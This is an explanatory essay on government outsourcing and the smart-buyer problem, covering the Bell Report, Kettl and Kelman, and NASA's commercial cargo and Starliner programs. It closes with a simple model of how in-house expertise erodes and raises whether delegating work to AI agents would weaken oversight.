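# The hollow state and the smart-buyer problem: what governments lose when they outsource core work, and whether AI agents would deepen the loss

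## What are the hollow state and the smart-buyer problem?

A hollow state is a government that pays for public services and is accountable for them but relies on outside organizations to deliver them. In some parts of the United States, for example, the state awards one overall contract for public mental health care and does almost nothing else. Private companies and nonprofits run the system and treat the patients. H. Brinton Milward, then director of the University of Arizona's School of Government and Public Policy, said in Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* that one can wander around such systems for days without finding a government employee who delivers care.

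The agency that awards the contract still has to decide what kind of care to buy, choose among the bidders and tell good treatment from bad, but it employs nobody who treats patients. This can lead to the smart-buyer problem, in which a government that no longer does a job knows too little to buy it well. American scholars of public administration developed the ideas of the hollow state and the smart-buyer problem in the 1990s. Officials in Washington had described the danger some thirty years earlier, when they were buying missiles and spacecraft.

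### The hollow state

*Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses "hollow state" as a metaphor for a government that relies more and more on outside bodies, many of them nonprofits, to provide social services and to "act in the name of the state". A nonprofit that decides who is eligible for treatment acts in the state's name, while a firm that sells paper to a ministry does not.

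A hollow state can work well or badly, since the term describes only who does the work. Milward thinks it is good for companies and nonprofits to help deliver public services, and worries only that governments may hand over services faster than they learn to control them. He and Keith Provan devoted much of their research together to which structures and incentives make contracted services effective. *Managing the hollow state* (Milward and Provan, 2003) draws on a study of mental health systems in four cities and a four-year study of one of them. In Government Executive, Milward wrote that reasonable performance requires some stability, some centralization between the government and its lead contractor, and enough money for the number of clients. He added that meeting these conditions takes a good deal of forethought by the government and the bidders.

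Milward and Provan asked how contracting affects the perceived legitimacy of the state, but did not answer the question. A mental health patient who only meets a nonprofit's staff may not credit the government for good treatment or know which officials to blame for bad treatment. This could happen even if the government is very skilled at buying care.

The British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes used a similar phrase, "hollowing out", more broadly, to describe the British state's loss of functions upward to the European Union, downward to special-purpose bodies and outward to agencies. This was part of a larger argument about how Britain was governed, and in *The New Governance*, Rhodes (1996) asked whether the fashionable word "governance" meant anything distinct from "government". For Rhodes, a function that moves from London to Brussels counts as hollowing out even if no contractor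 is involved. So does one that moves from a ministry to an agency whose staff are still civil servants and still know how to do the work. Neither makes a hollow state in Milward and Provan's narrower sense, which is the one that bears on what a government's own people know.

### The smart-buyer problem

When the political scientist Donald Kettl wrote *Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994), reformers on the left and right wanted to hand as many public functions as possible to private firms, expecting competition to bring efficiency. Kettl answered that American government had been working through private partners since the Second World War, with far less success than the advocates of competition promised, and that it had often been a poor judge of markets and an unintelligent consumer. He wanted government to become a "smart buyer", one that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. The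 British term is "intelligent customer".

Kettl's main claim is that the more imperfect the market in which the government buys, the greater the problems of governance and management. He found this pattern by studying federal purchasing of goods and services, a federal telecommunications system, the Superfund toxic waste cleanup program, nuclear weapons production, and state and local government contracting.

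An agency that buys office cleaning can find out what other offices pay, look at the floors, and change firms next year, so it can rely largely on competition to judge whether it is getting a good deal. An agency that buys nuclear warheads has few possible suppliers and no market price to compare. It has to rely on its own staff's knowledge instead, and it may no longer employ people who have that knowledge.

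Some large government markets have long been of this second kind. In 1958 military sales made up 5 percent of General Motors' sales and 99.2 percent of those of the Martin Company, an aircraft maker, according to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962). The Bell Report, as later writers call it after the bureau's director, David E. Bell, observed that firms like Martin depended for their existence on a single customer and not on the open market of economic theory.

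Kettl wanted a smarter government rather than a bigger one, and thought this would take political leadership and a change in the culture of the bureaucracy. He did not conclude that the government should do all such work itself.

### Principals, agents and contracts

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who performs it. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal and has its own interests. In an example from the Bell Report, a firm advises the government on the design of a weapons system and later seeks the contract to build it. The government cannot easily tell whether the firm recommended a design on its merits or to help its own future bid. Hiring a nonprofit does not remove the problem because, as the Bureau of the Budget noted, a nonprofit's managers also have a strong interest in its continuation and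 success. By 1962 it was widely agreed that an adviser should not compete for a system it had advised on. That rule removes one motive for slanted advice, but the government still knows less than its adviser.

A contract would close much of that gap if it could state in advance what should happen in every case that matters. Many contracts cannot, and economists call these incomplete. A contract to develop a new missile is incomplete because neither side can fix the objectives or the cost before the work begins. The government therefore used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which reimbursed the contractor's costs and added a set fee. Bell and his colleagues saw that this gave managers little reason to save money. It probably encouraged them to spend more under a tight deadline, and could encourage them to take longer when there was no deadline. Changes to the system after signing were often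 used to justify cost overruns. Each change reopens negotiations, and the side that understands the design has the advantage in them.

Social services face a different form of the same problem. In *Governing Networks in the Hollow State*, Klijn asked whether contracting out suits a hollow state at all, since people who govern through networks face uncertainty about knowledge, institutions and one another's strategies.

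Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing a task and find hard to write down. In the 1950s and early 1960s, companies had strong reasons to seek government research contracts, because the work gave them know-how that put them in a preferred position to win the production contracts that followed. The government had paid for the research, but much of what the engineers learned would have stayed with them. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, Bell argued before a House subcommittee in July 1962 that a government finds out only during development which competences it should keep, so in-house and contracted work need to overlap. If he was right, a government cannot work out in advance what it can safely outsource.

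These problems make each other worse. A buyer who lacks expertise writes a vaguer contract, which leaves more to an agent the buyer cannot easily check.

### The Bell Report

President John F. Kennedy asked for the review in July 1961. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year before the Second World War to an expected $12.4 billion in fiscal 1963, and about 80 percent of it went through institutions outside the federal government. Bell's staff sent questionnaires to 10 agencies and 71 government installations, universities and contractors, and interviewed people at 28 sites. The report was signed on April 30, 1962 by a group that included Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and James Webb, the head of NASA, who both ran agencies that depended on contractors.

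They concluded that the government should continue to rely heavily on contracts, because a partnership of public and private bodies was the fastest way to make progress. But they took it as given that full-time public officials must decide what work to undertake, when, by whom and at what cost, and must be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results. They wrote that the government, particularly the Department of Defense, had in recent years come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees perform functions that belonged to its top managers, though they believed the agencies were already correcting this.

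The more lasting part of the argument is that the government must keep both the final decision and enough technical competence that outside advice "does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". For example, an official may have to choose between two guidance systems, one of which a contractor's engineers recommend. If neither the official nor any colleague can follow the engineers' reasoning, and the official signs anyway, the contractor has in effect made the decision.

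The Bureau of the Budget warned that a series of contracts, "each wholly justified when considered on its own merits", might together erode the government's ability to manage its programs. An official who reviews contracts one at a time would miss this cumulative effect.

Bell and his colleagues were certain that contracting had already done some damage. Contractors could offer scientists better pay and facilities, and often seemed to get the more interesting assignments. Government laboratories had to help evaluate a growing number of contractors and train some of the contractors' less skilled staff, without any increase in the laboratories' own staff. Contractors' scientists could often advise at the highest levels when the government's own scientists could not. Bell and his colleagues thought the worst effect was that agencies could contract work out instead of repairing their own operations.

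The evidence for this came largely from questionnaires, interviews and earlier hearings. It is better evidence of what people inside the system believed than of how much worse the contracts turned out. The signatories also wanted Congress to raise federal salaries, as did the President, who pressed for it in identical letters to the leaders of both houses (Kennedy, 1962). This gave the signatories some reason to stress the loss of talent, but they were also criticizing their own agencies, and their main conclusion favored the contractors.

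They also described the remedy in nearly the words Kettl would later use. For contracting to work, the government first had to be a "sophisticated buyer" that knew what it wanted and how to get it. It often fell short. Agencies invited companies to propose whole missile or aircraft systems before anyone had worked out realistic specifications, so rival firms used scarce engineering talent on elaborate proposals. Officials knew far too little about how to judge whether they were getting a good product. Where they lacked technical criteria, they tended to check instead whether the contractor had followed administrative and fiscal procedures.

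The Defense Science Board (1962), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the Bell Report that September and accepted its warning about cumulative erosion. But the board worried that the remedy, "effective technical supervision", might grow so rigid that officials would tell contractors exactly what to do, and that the country would then lose some of its best sources of invention. It still wanted government laboratories strong enough to serve as "honest broker" and "sophisticated buyer". Both groups wanted an expert buyer but differed over how closely it should direct the work.

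### Inherently governmental functions

Some work is supposed to stay with public employees no matter what a contractor could offer. American policy calls this work inherently governmental, and regulation is the standard example. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let a majority of coal producers and miners set maximum hours and wages for the rest of the industry, ruling that Congress may not give such power to private parties with interests of their own. *Inherently Governmental Functions* (Hoe, Fenster and Dyschkant, 2018) credits the Bell Report with introducing the concept into contracting policy, although a 1959 Bureau of the Budget circular had already listed basic policymaking and police powers as unsuitable for management contracts.

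The Office of Management and Budget, the bureau's successor, gave a detailed definition in a 1979 circular. It covered functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. These fell into three categories: the use of discretionary government authority, as in prosecutions; the handling of public money; and a core of in-house ability in research, development and testing, sufficient for technical analysis and evaluation. Hoe and colleagues trace the last category to the Bell Report and illustrate it with a new military aircraft. Some federal employees must know enough to decide which development project to buy, judge whether it succeeds technically and manage problems along the way. The office protected only a core of this work, since the circular also listed research and development among the commercial activities that agencies could buy.

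In 1983 the office issued a new version that kept the first two categories and dropped the third without giving a reason. The remaining definition covered the exercise of discretion and value judgment, so a public employee had to make the decision, but it no longer mentioned the technical knowledge needed to make it well. Bell and his colleagues were worried about the official who signs for a guidance system he does not understand, and that official would seem to satisfy the 1983 definition.

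### Three abilities, and the question about AI

A government that outsources core work can lose the ability to specify what the work should achieve before anyone bids. It can also lose the ability to evaluate the work and notice faults that the contractor has missed or not reported. Finally, it can lose the ability to take the work back into public hands when a supplier fails or raises its price. Without that ability, even an official who has found a fault may have little to threaten the supplier with.

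Governments can now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. If a state gave its core work to these agents, would it lose these three abilities too, along with the competence to oversee the agents?

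## What must a government know to buy complex work well?

Scholars and officials agree that a government must be able to specify and evaluate what it buys, but they disagree about how much its staff must know about making it. A city can buy police cars without employing anyone who could design an engine, but a space agency buying a spacecraft to carry its own astronauts may need engineers who understand how the spacecraft works.

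### Kettl's three questions

In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kettl (2016) reduced smart buying to three questions: what to buy, who should supply it, and whether the government got what it paid for. An agency can get a bad result even when it can easily say what it wants. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, hired U.S. Investigative Services and other companies to check employees' backgrounds. It paid U.S. Investigative Services partly by the number of security clearances the company approved, which gave the company a reason to rush. Some of the company's employees falsified records, and the company had long certified investigations as complete when they were not. It cleared Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents from the National Security Agency, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington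 Navy Yard. To prevent this, the agency needed a better payment rule and someone to check the files, but probably not more technical knowledge.

Kettl thought failures of this kind were common. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, keeps a list of the 32 areas of government most prone to fraud, waste and mismanagement. By Kettl's count, half of them suffered from ineffective contract management. Another 24 areas had come off the list over 25 years, and he judged better contract management essential in half of those cases. He added that private companies make the same mistakes. Nearly 30 car makers, for example, had to recall vehicles because of airbags they bought from one supplier, Takata.

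### Kelman's case for managers

In *Remaking Federal Procurement*, a 2001 working paper, Steven Kelman agreed that government must be a smart buyer and said he would go further. Kelman had run the Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997, where he led the Clinton administration's effort to cut purchasing rules. He divided the buyer's work into three tasks: developing a business strategy, which covers the requirements, the type of contract and its incentives; selecting a supplier; and administering the contract. These tasks closely match Kettl's questions, but Kelman's business strategy also includes the payment rule, which is where the background checks first went wrong.

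According to Kelman, contracts took up 46 percent of the Defense Department's budget, 78 percent of NASA's and 94 percent of the Energy Department's. He argued that such agencies should treat contract management as a core competence, a skill that gets the attention of their most senior people because the agency's success depends on it. Most of them treated it as clerical work. Kelman cited Kettl's research on the Environmental Protection Agency, where scientists tried to get out of contract duties as quickly as they could and managers sometimes gave the job to poor performers.

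Kelman thought these agencies had a greater shortage of managers than of engineers. In his view, a good contract manager sets goals, brings the users and the contractor together, and measures results, much as a senior executive does. Many of the officials managing contracts were technical people who would rather have done the work themselves. They checked time cards and told the contractor's employees how to do their jobs.

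Kelman therefore concluded, unlike many engineers, that a government "need not know how to produce" what it buys. He accepted that a buyer may need technical knowledge at several points, such as when setting requirements, comparing technical proposals and judging whether a contractor's estimate of its hours is reasonable. But he distinguished knowledge of the contractor's field from knowledge of the government activity that the contract supports. If the Internal Revenue Service buys software for tax collection, it needs to know how its auditors work. It usually will, because it still employs them, though it may employ nobody who can write the software.

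Milward argued that in such cases the government should keep producing some of the service itself, since it had no other way to learn what the service cost to produce. Kelman disagreed, writing that it is easier to recognize a good idea than to come up with one, and easier to check whether a contractor has met a target than to know how to meet it. An agency could also weigh a bidder's past performance and so rely less on its own judgment of the technical plan. If it still needed specialists, it could recruit people with three to five years' experience in industry, or hire a separate company to advise it. It could even ask likely bidders to help shape the requirements, if it was careful about conflicts of interest.

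Kettl had mocked agencies that relied on such advisers, comparing one to a car buyer who cannot say what a car looks like or should cost. Kelman replied that in-house experts often have the wrong expertise. Knowing COBOL, an old business programming language, does not make a government programmer an expert in logistics software. This is a fair point about specialized fields, but a weaker argument for having no programmers at all, because someone who has written one kind of software may still notice when a contractor's schedule for another kind is absurd.

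Kelman supported his view with interviews of officials who managed contracts, virtually all of whom said contractors were easier to control than government employees. One described a security breach involving a contractor's employee and a federal employee. The contractor fired its employee within an hour, while the federal case had already taken 30 hours of staff time and was still unfinished. But the interviews are evidence that contractors obey, which does not help much if the official has asked for the wrong thing. Kelman also acknowledged that such control works better when the government can replace a contractor who performs badly.

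### Owning the technical baseline

By 2015 the Air Force had bought many systems that arrived late, cost too much or performed poorly. The organizing committee of a workshop held that year, recorded in the National Academies' *Why Owning the Technical Baseline for Acquisition Programs Is Important*, held that a key reason was too little technical knowledge inside the service. In the 1990s the Air Force had justified cutting its own engineers by citing total system performance responsibility, a policy of leaving the contractor to make a whole system work.

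The committee defined the technical baseline as the data and information that give a program office the knowledge to establish, trade off, verify, change, accept and sustain a system's functions, design characteristics, affordability, schedule and measured performance. The office does this "at the chosen level of the system hierarchy", so it might know a satellite's power system in detail but leave the details of individual battery cells to the supplier. To own the baseline, Air Force managers and staff must have enough technical knowledge of their programs to make "informed, timely, and independent decisions" about cost, schedule and performance risk.

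Claude Bolton of the Defense Acquisition University said that owning in this sense meant, in part, having ready access to the data and knowing which parts the government needs to validate the contractor's product. It does not mean buying all the data. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, set a more demanding standard. He thought the government had to understand the critical trade-offs behind a design, know which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and agree with the decisions.

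The definition does not require the Air Force to build anything or to employ all the experts itself. The committee's "government team" could include independent contractors and staff of federally funded research centers (nonprofits that work for the government under long-term arrangements), but not the program's prime contractor. Jon Ogg, a former chief engineer of the command that buys and maintains the Air Force's equipment, said the key was that everyone on the team could be trusted to put the government's interests first. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly requires the plant operators it licenses to understand the work they contract out.

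Kelman and the engineers agree that a government can hire some of its expertise, but they disagree about what an official needs to judge a design. Kelman expects the official to recognize whether the contractor's proposal is good. Griffin also wants the official to see the designs the contractor rejected, because a proposal can look excellent to someone who does not know that a safer option existed. Colonel Robert Strasser, who managed the B-2 bomber program, gave another reason for owning the baseline. A contractor's experts may retire, die or move to other programs while the government is still flying the aircraft.

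The workshop produced informed opinion and did not compare programs that had more engineers with programs that had fewer. Many of the speakers were engineers or acquisition officials, who might be expected to value engineers. Kelman had also warned against treating cost overruns as proof that the government buys badly. He cited research in which costs grew more, on average, for 47 large civilian projects, such as refineries and nuclear plants, than for the major weapons projects of the 1960s. He also pointed to the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb, which cost at most half as much as earlier bids after the Pentagon dropped many of its detailed military specifications. In that case, less government control over the design seems to have helped.

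### Computers and satellites

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the government is buying. Kettl had found that buying gets harder as the market becomes less perfect. Huitink (2017), in *Three Essays on Public Procurement*, identified several sources of that difficulty. Two are uncertainty about what the product should be and asset specificity, which is how much a seller must invest in equipment and skills that are useful only to this customer. He also included the number of other sellers and the share of a seller's revenue that comes from the government, since both affect the balance of power between buyer and seller. These factors were part of a theory of when governments contract out, which he left for others to test.

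Huitink tested whether complex products attract fewer bidders, using federal purchases of information technology. He expected complexity to deter sellers who feared investments they could not use elsewhere. But simple products might deter sellers too, because each would expect many rivals and a low chance of winning. The two effects mostly cancelled out, though he thought they might be stronger in large programs that last for years. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a product's complexity how much competition there will be.

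The four things that seem to matter most in the dispute between Kelman and the engineers are how well the buyer can measure quality, how new the product is, how many sellers there are, and how much it costs to switch sellers.

Suppose an agency needs 5,000 office computers. Its staff can say which programs they run, and several companies publish prices for machines that run them. The agency can test a sample in a week, return faulty machines and buy from someone else next year. Kelman's manager can do all of this without knowing how to design a processor. Asking Griffin's questions would waste money here, because the maker's reasons for rejecting another circuit board don't matter if the computer works and the price is good. The engineers could accept this within their own approach if they chose to own the baseline only at the level of the whole computer.

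Suppose the agency wants a satellite that can detect small forest fires, using a sensor that nobody has flown before. Firefighters can say how small a fire they need to see and how soon, but not whether an extra minute of warning would add $5 million to the cost or $500 million. The agency needs engineers to work that out before it writes the requirements, or it will have to take the bidders' word for it.

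Suppose the winning company proposes a light mirror that unfolds in space, after rejecting a heavier one with no moving parts. An official following Kelman's approach would tie payment to the quality of the images, consider the company's record and hire an outside optics firm to review the plan. An official following Griffin's would also ask what the heavier mirror would have cost, and whether the company rejected it because that was better for the government or because the lighter one would help the company win other business.

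The difference matters if the folding mechanism jams in a test two years later. The company says it has found the cause and wants to skip another round of testing to meet the launch date. Nobody can measure the images yet. The company's record with older satellites is weak evidence about a mechanism it has never built, and a new supplier would have to start again. The official has to judge the explanation now. The outside firm can help if it has followed the design from the start and seen the test data. But the agency must have known early on that it would need that help, and it must still decide what to do if the firm and the company disagree.

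In this case the engineers are right that the buyer needs to understand the design, and Kelman is right that some of the people who understand it can be hired from outside. If the agency later buys a tenth satellite of the same design, it can learn from the first nine, so the purchase will be somewhat more like buying computers.

### NASA's cargo contracts and the price of a rocket

NASA is a useful test because it has tried buying space transport as a service. It was about to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. According to the House Science Committee's *NASA's Commercial Cargo Providers* (2011), NASA had spent $500 million since 2005 on a program in which SpaceX and Orbital Sciences were to show they could deliver cargo. SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket in this period for about $300 million, plus about $90 million for the smaller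 Falcon 1, which contributed some of the technology. These are SpaceX's figures, and NASA verified them.

NASA's analysts compared this with what their own cost model, which drew on past government projects and had no commercial ones in its database, would have predicted. The first estimate was $3,977 million for a traditional NASA development and $1,695 million for a more commercial approach, both in 2010 dollars (NASA, 2015). Scientific American reported that NASA staff then visited SpaceX and found that more of the rocket's hardware came off the shelf or from the Falcon 1 than the analysts had assumed. The updated estimates were $1,383 million under a cost-plus contract and $443 million at a fixed price.

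The first estimate suggests that a government rocket would have cost about ten times as much as the commercial one, and the updated estimates reduce that to about three times. Both ratios rely on a cost model, since NASA never built its own Falcon 9. The fixed-price estimate is close to what SpaceX spent, but the analysts made it after looking at SpaceX's hardware, so it was not a prediction. NASA also cautioned that these were not budget estimates and left out some costs that a NASA project would include.

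With those limits, the comparison supports Kelman. NASA let a company design its own rocket, and the rocket was almost certainly cheaper than one NASA would have developed in its usual way. But the comparison also shows that a buyer can badly misjudge a price when it does not know what is inside the product. Before the visit, an offer to develop the rocket for $1.5 billion would have looked reasonable. The people who corrected the estimate could do so because they understood the hardware they saw. NASA still employed many engineers, so we cannot infer from the cargo program how well a government without them would have done.

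### The Starliner test flight

In 2014 NASA extended this approach from cargo to astronauts, awarding fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies would own their vehicles and NASA would buy rides. NASA would rely mostly on insight, which meant monitoring the companies' work, and less on oversight, which meant directing it.

Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. In June 2024 it carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams toward the space station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the spacecraft. Controllers recovered four, and Starliner docked. NASA later sent it home empty, and another thruster failed during the descent. One more failure on the same control axis would have killed anyone on board, according to The Space Review's *We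 failed them* (2026). Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, about nine months after leaving for a mission planned to last eight to 14 days.

NASA appointed an independent team to investigate and published the team's findings in February 2026. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organizations had behaved, and named three root causes. First, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions they had been tested for. Second, NASA's commercial crew program accepted more risk in order to have two successful companies. Third, NASA's hands-off approach at the start of the program left it without enough data or knowledge of the system.

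The investigators' description of this last cause comes close to the engineers' case for owning the baseline. In a passage reproduced in Robert Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, they criticized NASA for "accepting a development vehicle as a service", meaning that it had treated a new spacecraft as if it were already a proven service. The agreements for the early work barred NASA's teams from giving feedback during key design phases, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the comments they submitted. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote in a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026) that NASA had not completely understood Boeing's design compromises and inadequate testing.

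One of the flaws was in Starliner's propulsion system, which was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two faults but could not. The flaw had been in the design since early development, according to SpaceQ's (2026) report on the investigation, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight. Engineers who had followed the design trade-offs from the beginning would have had a better chance of noticing it.

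Zimmerman, who writes about spaceflight and opposes tighter government control of it, argued that the investigators had blamed the wrong thing, because SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and built a capsule that works. He thought NASA should stop buying from companies that do bad work. The objection is serious because a cause present in both cases cannot alone explain why one failed. SpaceX had certified its capsule by 2020 and had flown 12 crewed missions by the time of a June 2026 audit, though *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* notes that SpaceX also had technical problems in the early years.

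But SpaceX's success shows only that a hands-off buyer can do well if it picks a good supplier, not that NASA could tell beforehand which supplier was good. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space and its use of parts that had flown before, and so accepted unrealistic launch schedules. Kelman had hoped that past performance would reduce the buyer's need for technical judgment. With Starliner, Boeing's record seems to have given NASA a reason not to use the judgment it had. Zimmerman is right that a buyer learns which companies are good by trying them, but trying Starliner put the two people on board at risk.

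Some of what went wrong was poor contract management of the kind Kelman described. NASA OIG found that NASA did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training. NASA therefore never fully analyzed the failures in the simulator, and better engineers would not have helped unless someone had asked for the data.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their limits allowed, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. Isaacman wrote that earlier investigations had often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure and sometimes got even that wrong. During the 2024 flight, some of the people involved felt they had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. A buyer in that position needs technical knowledge to make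 its case and managers who want to hear it.

Having two suppliers both helped and hurt NASA. It could bring its astronauts home only because it could turn to SpaceX. But managers who wanted to keep two suppliers had a reason to be lenient with the weaker one, and witnesses told the investigators that people believed the program's management could succeed only if Starliner launched. Competition protects a buyer much less if the buyer thinks it must keep both suppliers than if it is willing to drop one.

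The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and Isaacman was judging decisions that NASA had mostly made under earlier leaders. He accepted that NASA bore much of the responsibility because it had managed the contract and launched the crew. NASA buys its large Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, differently. Its officials told reporters that the agency owns much of the rocket's design and oversees the subcontractors more directly.

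NASA will have to buy more flights from Boeing or SpaceX to keep the space station fully crewed through 2030, and decide whether Boeing has fixed Starliner. Its auditors warned that limits on NASA's workforce may hold back oversight and delay technical fixes. When asked whether NASA was watching SpaceX closely enough, Isaacman said the agency's engineers had "lost muscle memory" and needed to be able to examine a problem themselves, whichever company had built the spacecraft.

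## How does outsourcing wear down the buyer's expertise?

Isaacman said that NASA's engineers had lost muscle memory, and he thought the loss had built up over years. In a February 2026 directive, published by SpacePolicyOnline.com in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026), he wrote that NASA had grown more dependent on contractors for core work, from engineering and operations to manufacturing and repair. He blamed this dependence for eroding the agency's abilities and adding well over a billion dollars a year in overhead. In a statement quoted in SAN's *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*, he said that contractors made up 75 percent of the agency's workforce.

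### Less practice

An engineer learns to judge a design partly by building and testing things. Someone who has tested spacecraft valves knows how long a test should take and which readings look wrong. If a contractor does the testing, its engineers gain this tacit knowledge, while the agency's engineers receive only a report.

A committee that reviewed NASA in 2024 was worried about contracts in which the agency buys a service and pays the company as it reaches milestones. According to the National Academies' *Continued success at NASA at risk due to budget and program mismatch*, excessive use of these contracts takes NASA employees away from hands-on work and can keep them from developing technical expertise and leadership skills. The committee also warned, in findings reproduced in NASA Watch's *NAS report cites significant issues affecting NASA's future viability*, that misusing such contracts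 for first-of-a-kind missions could erode NASA's ability to oversee its programs. The loss is probably greatest on these missions because the early work on a new kind of spacecraft teaches engineers the most.

Hans Koenigsmann, a committee member who had retired from SpaceX, said that NASA had made "amazing progress" with the new contracts. But he also said that the contracts left NASA's staff worried about how much hands-on work would remain, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Augustine*. These experts' warnings do not measure how much skill NASA has lost.

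An agency can also take practice away from its engineers without hiring a contractor. In September, only seven months after Isaacman issued his directive, Delaware Public Media's *NASA moves engineers out of labs, raising concerns about spacecraft production* (2026) reported that NASA had been moving engineers out of its labs to reduce waste, and that this might limit its ability to build spacecraft.

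### Losing people

A contract gives managers a reason to cut staff, because once a company is responsible for the work, the agency's own engineers look like a duplicate cost. The Air Force made this argument when it cut its engineers in the 1990s. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond hollowing out*, cite scholars who believe governments have reduced their permanent staff on the assumption that they can hire outside help whenever they need it. Isaacman similarly blamed an assumption that outsourcing would make NASA's workforce more flexible. But the agency's engineers are also the people who would notice if the company's work was bad.

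Other experts leave by choice. Norman Augustine, a retired chief executive of Lockheed Martin who led the 2024 committee, said in Payload's *New report warns NASA is spread too thin* that people "disappear very quickly" when an agency outsources too much, because good engineers do not want to be contract managers.

Contractors can often offer an agency's engineers a better job. Physics Today's *NASA urged to boost R&D at expense of near-term missions* noted that private employers frequently offer better pay, benefits and flexibility, and that NASA is no longer the only place to do challenging hands-on work in space exploration. A company that has just won a contract also needs people who understand the work, and the agency's engineers already do. The best engineers will usually have the most offers, so an agency that loses a tenth of its engineers may lose more than a tenth of its expertise.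 Augustine's criticism of outsourcing is more credible because he spent much of his career at a contractor, but he was giving a manager's impression, not a count of who left.

The slowest loss comes from no longer hiring beginners. If an agency outsources the routine calculations and tests it used to give new engineers, it has less reason to hire any. An engineer with 15 years' experience in 2040 has to start in 2025, but the agency may not notice the gap for a decade because its senior engineers are still there.

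There is less direct evidence for this than for the other losses. FLYING, summarizing the 2024 report, wrote that too much reliance on contractors had eroded NASA's "talent pipeline". In March 2026 Isaacman announced NASA Force, a plan to recruit engineers from industry for about two years each. *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that plenty of young people wanted to work at NASA but that the agency needed people from industry to "help season our workforce". NASA would be short of experienced people if it had hired too few beginners years before, but the departure of about 4,000 employees in the previous year, some through early retirement, could explain the shortage on its own.

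### Records and overseers

A company that designs and maintains a system accumulates test results, drawings and notes on designs it rejected. The government's right to see them depends on a contract that officials signed before they knew which records would matter. NASA's right to Boeing's simulator data, for example, was limited. An agency without the records cannot use them to train new staff or give them to a rival supplier, which makes the other losses harder to repair.

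An agency that is short of experts may hire one company to watch another. This can work if the overseer is independent. But the overseer may hope to win business from the company it is checking, or may benefit if the agency outsources more. The weapons advisers described in the Bell Report had a similar conflict.

English hospitals may have a mild version of this problem. They hire management consultants to advise on outsourcing services such as cleaning, and on contracts under which private investors pay for a building and the hospital repays them over many years. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The management consultancy effect*, found that hospitals spending more on consultants outsourced a larger share of their non-clinical services. Consultants earn fees from advising on such contracts, so they may have encouraged hospitals to sign them. But a hospital that had already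 decided to outsource its cleaning might also hire consultants to help, and we cannot tell from the data which happened.

Britain even outsourced some of the training of the civil servants and local officials who buy services and manage contracts. The main training program was the Commissioning Academy. An independent nonprofit ran it at a loss and without central funding, according to WiredGov's *Preparing to Procure*. There was evidence that the training helped, and nobody accused the nonprofit of a conflict of interest.

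### Why the saving comes first

A government that outsources a service to a cheaper provider sees the saving in its next budget. It loses expertise more slowly, as officials forget what they knew and retire one at a time without being replaced. For the first few years, officials who used to do the work themselves oversee the contractor, so an early evaluation may overstate the benefits of outsourcing.

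The public management scholar Janine O'Flynn argued in ETHOS's *Rethinking Public Service Delivery for the 21st Century* (2013) that governments pay the most attention to whether an outside provider can do something better or more cheaply, and less to the cost of choosing and monitoring the provider. Strategic costs, including the loss of core competences, barely get a mention "until there is a scandal". By then the officials who made the decision may have moved on.

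A small model can show how the delay works. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real agency. Let K be the agency's expertise, with 1 as full strength. Let h be the share of the work that its own staff do, and d the share of expertise that it loses each year as people forget or leave. Staff also learn from the work they do, so that

next year's K = (1 − d)K + dh.

If the agency does all its own work, h is 1, the learning exactly replaces the loss, and K stays at 1. Suppose d is 0.1 and the agency outsources 80 percent of the work, so h falls to 0.2. After one year K is still 0.92, and an auditor might see nothing wrong. K is about 0.67 after five years and 0.48 after ten. If nothing changed, K would eventually settle at 0.2, the share of work the agency kept.

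If the agency takes all the work back after ten years, K rises again but takes about sixteen more years to reach 0.9. The agency learns fastest at the start, when it has the most to relearn, and slows as it approaches full strength.

This version assumes that people can learn from the work even if few experts remain to teach them. If newcomers can learn only from experts, learning also depends on how many experts remain, so the learning term becomes dhK. K then falls to about 0.43 after ten years. When the work comes back, the remaining experts train just enough people to replace those who leave, so K stays at 0.43.

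| Years since outsourcing | K if staff learn from the work | K if staff learn only from experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 (all work returns) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

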